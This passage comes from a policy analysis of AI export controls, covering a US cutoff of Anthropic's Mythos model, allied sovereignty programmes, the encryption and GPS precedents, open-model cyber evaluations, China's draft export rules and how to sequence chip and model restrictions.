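Some Europeans thought the alarm was excessive. The legal scholar Christakis argued that nobody should read the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, whether or not the security concern was justified. He is probably right about the motive, but the motive may not matter much to a hospital that loses its software, since an accidental cutoff is as disruptive as a deliberate one.

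It is harder to show that the shutdown changed what allies are building. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the directive. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years and would triple the European Union's data center capacity in five to seven years. The Commission had not decided how to pay for it, and only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement to buy European.

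As with Chinese chips, the effort existed before the denial. The shutdown may help the effort's supporters win money and stricter buying rules, but speeches made in the same week can't show that it did. A fair test would be whether European governments later spend more than they had planned or European companies move work away from American models.

### Why most countries can't build their own

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that revocable access to AI models pushes countries toward having their own, particularly for defending computer networks. Attackers can use open-weight models or misuse commercial accounts, while a country that has lost access to the best models has to defend itself with weaker ones. Their argument builds on Farrell and Newman's theory that using a chokepoint encourages others to leave the network.

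Their main precedent is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. China built one too, and Russia revived its Soviet-era system.

GPS shows that even allies will pay for a duplicate when they can't be sure of supply, but it is a poor guide to whether they will succeed with AI. An accurate enough navigation system stays useful for many years, while a country that builds a leading AI model soon has to build another, usually at a higher price. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, a rate that raises it almost fourteenfold in three years.

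The existing programs are also small compared with the clusters that train leading models. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's effort, uses about 5 megawatts, and a single such cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. The European Union plans four or five large data centers with about 100,000 processors each. Europe would have to import the processors, and even five centers together would have fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

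Many of these programs replace one form of dependence with another. About 70% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for help with a huge data center campus.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think that only the United States and China are on a credible path to building leading models independently. They recommend a cheaper form of self-sufficiency, in which a government stores the weights of good open models and owns enough computing power to run them for essential services. They put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

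Backfire would therefore look different among allies. Fear of an American cutoff is unlikely to bring France to parity sooner, but a country with a working fallback has less to lose if it is cut off. American leverage could shrink even if the allies' own models stay well behind. Since many of the best open models are Chinese, these fallbacks may also bring Chinese developers more users.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalizing from a single episode. They answer those who consider it an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 supports their argument, although the government didn't need an export control in that case because OpenAI went along with a request.

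### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software is the closest precedent for controlling something that anyone can copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the 1990s the US government put strong encryption in the same legal category as weapons and limited sales abroad, hoping to keep secure communications from adversaries. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software. American companies pressed for change, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

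According to James Lewis, foreign competitors gained from the encryption controls only until Washington lifted them, so the damage can be temporary. But buyers of encryption software in 2000 had less reason than today's AI customers to fear that Washington would reverse its policy again.

The parallel with encryption works well for open-weight models, which spread in the same way, but is much weaker for closed ones. A good programmer could turn a published encryption method into software that ran on an ordinary computer, but training a leading AI model from a published description still takes a data center and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also had to give customers a copy of their encryption software, while an AI developer can keep its weights on its own machines.

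A sound encryption method can also protect messages for decades, so one leak could defeat the control permanently, whereas a leaked AI model may be second-rate within a year. In reply to people who expect AI controls to fail as the encryption controls did, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country shut out of the best models for months or years suffers during that time, even if the controls later fail.

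American law could be another obstacle to controlling published weights. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unclear whether weights count as speech.

### How close are the Chinese open models?

Withholding an American model achieves less if a rival can download something nearly as good. In July 2026, UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on hacking tasks, where governments worry most about misuse. It found that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model on these tasks, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

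Moonshot released Kimi K3 soon afterward, on July 16, and it did better than GLM-5.2. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one test, models had to write working attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

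The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better guide.

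Neither test included defenders trying to stop the attack. UK AISI and CAISI also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

These results partly contradict the claim that restricting models is pointless because the same capabilities are freely available. In July 2026, no open model had the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic made the narrower claim that other public models could do what the government's demonstration had shown. That claim and these results can both be true, because finding a simple flaw is much easier than turning a flaw into a full attack.

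But a restriction probably gains only months. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The June directive at first hindered this preparation, because it took the models away from defenders too. The June 26 exemption suited the purpose better, but it came two weeks later and covered only Mythos 5.

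### Did American controls encourage open models?

Controls on chips may have made China's open models more successful. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers "forked" software projects related to language models, which means making their own copy to work on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also put more emphasis on methods that save computing power.

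A connection is plausible. A developer that is short of chips can't serve many customers itself, but if it publishes its weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware.

The fork counts are weak evidence that this happened. ChatGPT appeared within two months of the October 2022 controls, so Chinese interest in language models would have grown quickly anyway. Beijing had also supported open-source software since at least 2015. Jin and colleagues describe an association and don't claim causation.

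Price gives users another reason to choose Chinese models. UK AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Many customers would accept a somewhat weaker model at those prices even if they fully trusted Washington.

American companies are among the users of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies regularly refer to these models in their papers, although American patents hardly mention them. The Little Tech Association, a trade group for small technology companies, reported that nearly half of the startup founders in a survey ran most of their working systems on open-weight models. That figure covers models from every country, so it doesn't show how many founders use Chinese ones.

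In July 2026 some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others responded in a joint statement (Microsoft, 2026) that open weights are an important part of American leadership in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the original statement, and they were raising concerns about Chinese open models in Washington that week. Their closed models compete with open ones, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind.

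Such a ban would restrict what Americans can use but do little to limit what China can build. Chinese developers would still have the weights, and so would users elsewhere. Just Security similarly objects to shutting down American open-weight development, arguing that this would steer the rest of the world toward Chinese models. That objection is strongest for models no better than those China already publishes. But publishing a model with abilities that no open model has would give China those abilities immediately and permanently.

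### Beijing drafts its own controls

As a supplier of AI models, China now faces the same choice. Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models and consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

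On October 16 China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licenses, including some that involve models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

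The draft is almost the reverse of the June directive. Washington cut off use of two models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control, while Beijing would let foreigners keep using Chinese models online but would restrict transfer of the technology. The Chinese approach preserves more leverage, because foreign customers would come to depend on a service that Beijing could later interrupt.

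CNAS called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing position on open models. If the ministry grants open-source licenses freely, little will change. If it holds back the best models, countries that chose Chinese weights as insurance against Washington will keep the copies they have downloaded but won't get later improvements. Within a year or two, those copies could be far behind. The governments and companies that rely on them would then have a reason to pay for open models from elsewhere, including the United States.

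## When, and in what order, should compute and model weights be restricted?

A ban on chipmaking machines takes years to reduce a rival's computing power, while a developer can cut off access to its models in a day. The right time for either restriction depends on when an advantage in AI would matter most.

The hypothetical timing example shows how much this matters. If a ban begins in year 0, 5 or 10, the rival reaches parity in year 10, 12 or 14, respectively. Suppose the advantage matters only during a critical four-year period. The table counts how many of those years the rival spends without the product.

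| Denial begins | Critical period in years 0–4 | Critical period in years 5–9 | Critical period in years 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Year 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An immediate ban is the only one that helps if the critical period starts at once, but it is useless if the period starts in year 10, because the rival catches up just as the period begins. A government that considered the three periods equally likely would expect about 2.7 years of cover from an immediate ban, 2 from a ban in year 5 and 1.3 from a ban in year 10. A ban in year 10 can be the best choice only if the late period is more likely than the other two combined.

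All of this assumes that denial speeds the rival up. If the rival was already working as hard as it could, an immediate ban delays parity to year 17 and covers every period in the table.

### Amodei's case for an early critical period

In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such AI, and he thought China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while.

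Amodei's argument depends heavily on whether the lead lasts. He wrote that because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If that happens, it hardly matters whether the controls also bring Chinese chip parity forward from 2036 to 2033, because the lead will be too large to close by then. But he called this only a possibility. If the lead fades, China will enter the 2030s with powerful AI and whatever chip industry the controls encouraged.

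He also thought that efficient methods like DeepSeek's strengthened the case for controls, because when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on better models and still want as many chips as they can get. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. If so, DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what people should have expected. On this account, the chip shortage was not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, so they are not an example of controls backfiring, as is often claimed. However, the fourfold figure is his own estimate, and he has a competing interest because he runs a rival company.

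It is debatable whether the controls have kept millions of chips from China. The low estimates for smuggled chips, foreign cloud services and Huawei's 2026 output add up to the equivalent of about two million H100s. Many companies share that supply, and American companies have far more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that found the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the rules. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks closing the loopholes now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

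### AI that speeds up AI research

The case for an early critical period strengthened in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

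*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

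Faster research brings the critical period closer and makes a lead of a given length worth more. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If research moved twice as fast, a gap of that length would contain as much progress as 8 to 14 months did before. If it moved 1.4 times as fast, the gap would contain about 6 to 10 months' worth.

Supporters of early denial less often mention that AI could also speed up a rival's chip development. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten semiconductor research and development. Suppose AI doubles the rival's pace from year 5 onward. An immediate ban that would have been effective until year 10 is then effective only until year 7.5, and covers two and a half years of a critical period from year 5 to year 9. Nobody knows whether AI can speed up lithography that much, since much of the work is polishing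 mirrors and waiting for test results. But the possibility makes it riskier to assume that China's chip industry will keep its current pace while AI research accelerates.

### Adoption over decades

Others doubt that there is a short critical period. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first with a technology matters less than using it widely across the economy. Such wide adoption usually takes decades. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, summarizes Ding's view and adds that there is no finish line in AI. The group finds it hard to imagine a six- or nine-month lead deciding a conflict between the United States and China.

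The group goes too far in describing AI progress as incremental, energy-hungry gains toward faster chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it found. But Ding's own argument can hold even if progress is rapid. Hospitals, factories and armies would still have to reorganize around the new models, and a country that did this well with slightly worse AI could come out ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly doubts that a small advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy and skilled workers.

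If every year for several decades matters about equally, the three critical periods no longer affect the choice, and the government is again weighing years of denial against years of leverage. In the example, each five years of waiting shortens denial by three years. If leverage ends when the ban begins, waiting also adds five years of leverage, so it makes sense for a government that values a year of leverage at more than about seven months of denial. If the seller somehow keeps its leverage until parity, the threshold rises to a year and a half of denial. People who agree with Ding often value leverage and market share highly, which is why they tend to favor selling.

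But Ding's argument doesn't lead straight to that conclusion. Chinese companies need chips to run models for millions of customers, so a shortage of chips slows adoption as well as research. Selling chips to China could therefore speed up adoption, which Ding thinks matters most. Anthropic, whose timeline is much shorter than his, also worries about Chinese adoption. In one of its scenarios for 2028, China gains the advantage by using slightly weaker models more widely.

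### Four pacing policies

A government unsure which timeline is right can still choose how to pace its controls. The main options differ in what officials need to know and in the incentives each gives the rival.

| Policy | What officials need to know | How it fails | The rival's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate full denial | Who the suppliers are, and which routes need closing | Leaks, or a critical period that comes after parity | Build substitutes and smuggle |
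| A fixed number of generations behind | How good the best products are, and how many weaker ones would match them | Old limits, or large purchases of weaker products | Keep buying, but prepare if a cutoff seems likely |
| Controls held until a trigger | Whether the trigger has been met | Late action, after the goods have arrived | Stockpile, and hide progress toward the trigger |
| Monitored access that the seller can withdraw | Who the customers are and what they are doing | Front companies, split orders, results the customer keeps | Use the service and build a fallback |

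Immediate denial is attractive mainly because it requires the least information about the rival. Officials don't have to measure Chinese progress or predict the year it becomes dangerous. But they need to close other routes to the technology quickly, because the rival feels the full threat from the first day even if the denial is incomplete.

Keeping a rival a fixed number of generations behind, as the old sliding scale did, gives it less reason to replace its supplier. This works better for machines than for AI chips, because a buyer can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Officials would therefore have to limit the number of chips as well as their quality. The lag in years also changes with the pace of new generations, even if the policy stays the same. A two-generation lag is four years if a new generation appears every two years, but only two if one appears every year.

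Holding controls until a trigger is reached works only if officials can measure the trigger in time. Anthropic's experience with its own warning threshold for AI-driven research suggests that this is hard. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from the figures in it that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. American officials trying to judge the pace of research inside a Chinese company would know far less than Anthropic, which had full access to its own records.

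One advantage of a trigger over immediate denial is that it can give the rival a reason to hold back. This works only if the trigger depends on something the rival controls, such as supplying AI to a particular military program, and not on general progress in AI.

Monitored access comes closest to letting a government postpone the decision. The rival rents computing power and never owns the chips, so it can't stockpile them, and the seller can cut off access when a critical period begins. Some of the monitoring is already possible. Ansari notes that cloud companies record chip use, power and network traffic for billing. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Customers can also divide a job among several providers.

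Stronger monitoring would use a meter on each chip to count its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. A program that began today would therefore be ready in about five and a half to eight years, which is too late for the critical period Amodei has in mind but early enough for one that starts in ten years.

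The bigger weakness of rented chips is that customers keep the models they train on them. A Chinese developer can train a model in Malaysia and take the weights home. Cutting off the developer's access later will not recover those weights, so monitored access is safer for running models than for training them.

### Why a promise to keep selling is hard to believe

A generational lag and monitored access both work best if the buyer expects supply to continue. The US government has made that hard to expect by reversing itself on ZTE, the H20 and Anthropic's models. In November 2026 it also restricted remote access to chips that Chinese companies had been renting openly.

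Some of those decisions favored the buyers, but a reversal in either direction shows that the rules can change. Even a modest risk of a cutoff matters, because a cutoff costs an unprepared company far more than preparing would, and the risk adds up over the life of a data center. If the chance of a cutoff is 15% a year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 56%.

A president can't promise much on behalf of Congress or the next president. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for some AI chips, while members of Congress were drafting laws to tighten the rules. The Internet Governance Project lists five such bills, including one that would make it law to deny advanced chips to adversaries. Chinese buyers therefore have to guess which part of the American government will set the rules.

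The difficulty would remain even if Washington became more consistent. A government that sells now to deny later will want to stop selling at the start of the critical period, which is when the buyer needs the supply most. Everyone can see this, and prominent Americans say it openly. In September 2026 Amodei, a chief executive, used a personal blog post to call for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry treated the post as evidence of American policy, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

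This badly weakens the case for waiting, because a ban in year 10 gives no advantage during a late critical period if fear of the ban has already driven the rival to parity. For products that Chinese companies already expect to lose, much of the harm that denial would do to the United States may already have happened. A promise to keep selling is more believable for products with little military value, because Washington would have less reason to break it.

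### Tools, chips and models

One way to choose an order is to count back from the critical period. Suppose a ban on tools and components takes five years to make a large difference to China's computing power, a ban on chips takes one year, and a ban on access to models takes effect at once. For a critical period starting in 2034, Washington would need to restrict tools by 2029 and chips by 2033. For one starting in 2028, it would have needed to restrict tools by 2023, so the urgent step now would be to restrict chips by 2027.

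This is the best argument for restricting tools and components before chips, but it holds only if the critical period comes late. If Amodei is right, the chips sold in those years would train the decisive models. A Chinese cloud executive quoted by Anthropic also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips would give China computing power without making it much more dependent on American suppliers.

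Most of the best chips are already restricted, so putting chipmaking machines first would now mean reopening chip sales while tightening the rules on machines. As long as China's chip factories are sold out, moderate imports would probably not take many orders from Chinese chipmakers and could help them sell abroad. Anthropic suggests that China could export its own older chips if American ones met demand at home. Anyone who expects the critical period within about five years should keep both controls. Someone who expects it much later has a reasonable case for relaxing chip controls, provided the allies really do block sales of the machines.

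In congressional testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools to make them, taken together, the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. That ranks them above models, and there are good reasons to restrict them first. Officials can count chips and find the large data centers that use them. Amodei points out that someone might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth. A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, and Anthropic thinks it would hamper distillation, which also takes computing power. Restrictions on access to models can wait, because a developer can withdraw access at any time.

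The argument for restricting models sooner has become stronger as AI has taken on a larger role in research. Anthropic says Chinese developers use American models for distillation and as tools in their own AI research. If AI help accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, access to the best models gives a rival some of the same help. Waiting until the critical period to restrict models would be too late, because the rival would already have used them to build its own. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by organizations based in China and other restricted regions from using its models, wherever those companies operate. It has a commercial interest in a rule that would make its competitors do the same.

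Protecting unpublished weights from theft should come first, whatever the timing of other restrictions. Weights can't be recovered once someone has copied them, and protecting them takes nothing away from paying customers, so it gives a rival little new reason to build substitutes.

### Later agreements on AI safety

Denial may also reduce the United States' leverage if governments later negotiate to slow AI development or limit certain kinds of training. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. After full denial, Washington could only offer to resume sales, and that offer loses value as Chinese substitutes improve.

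Monitoring built into chips could help countries check that others were keeping an agreement, but only if they all used chips that had it. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips is ending about as fast as engineers could develop the monitoring. If restrictions lead Chinese developers to train on Huawei's chips, American suppliers lose the chance to build monitoring into Chinese data centers.

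Anthropic replies that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. A close race gives companies on both sides a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments a reason to avoid rules. A large lead also lets the leader slow down without being overtaken. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recounts that Amodei once thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The last step of his plan is to try to get democracies and authoritarian governments to coordinate.

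The reply is persuasive about unilateral slowing, but the current lead is too short for what Amodei wants. If the United States stopped for a year with a lead of four to seven months, it would fall behind unless China slowed down too. A lead of 12 to 24 months could cover a one-year delay, though the delay would use up all of a 12-month lead.

It is less persuasive about getting an agreement. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objects that Amodei asks Washington to hold China back while accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Beijing may decide that an agreement signed from far behind would make its position permanent. Or it may decide that, with so few chips, it has more to gain from limits on everyone than from a race it is losing. Its choice probably depends on whether Washington offers anything in return and whether Beijing believes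 the offer.
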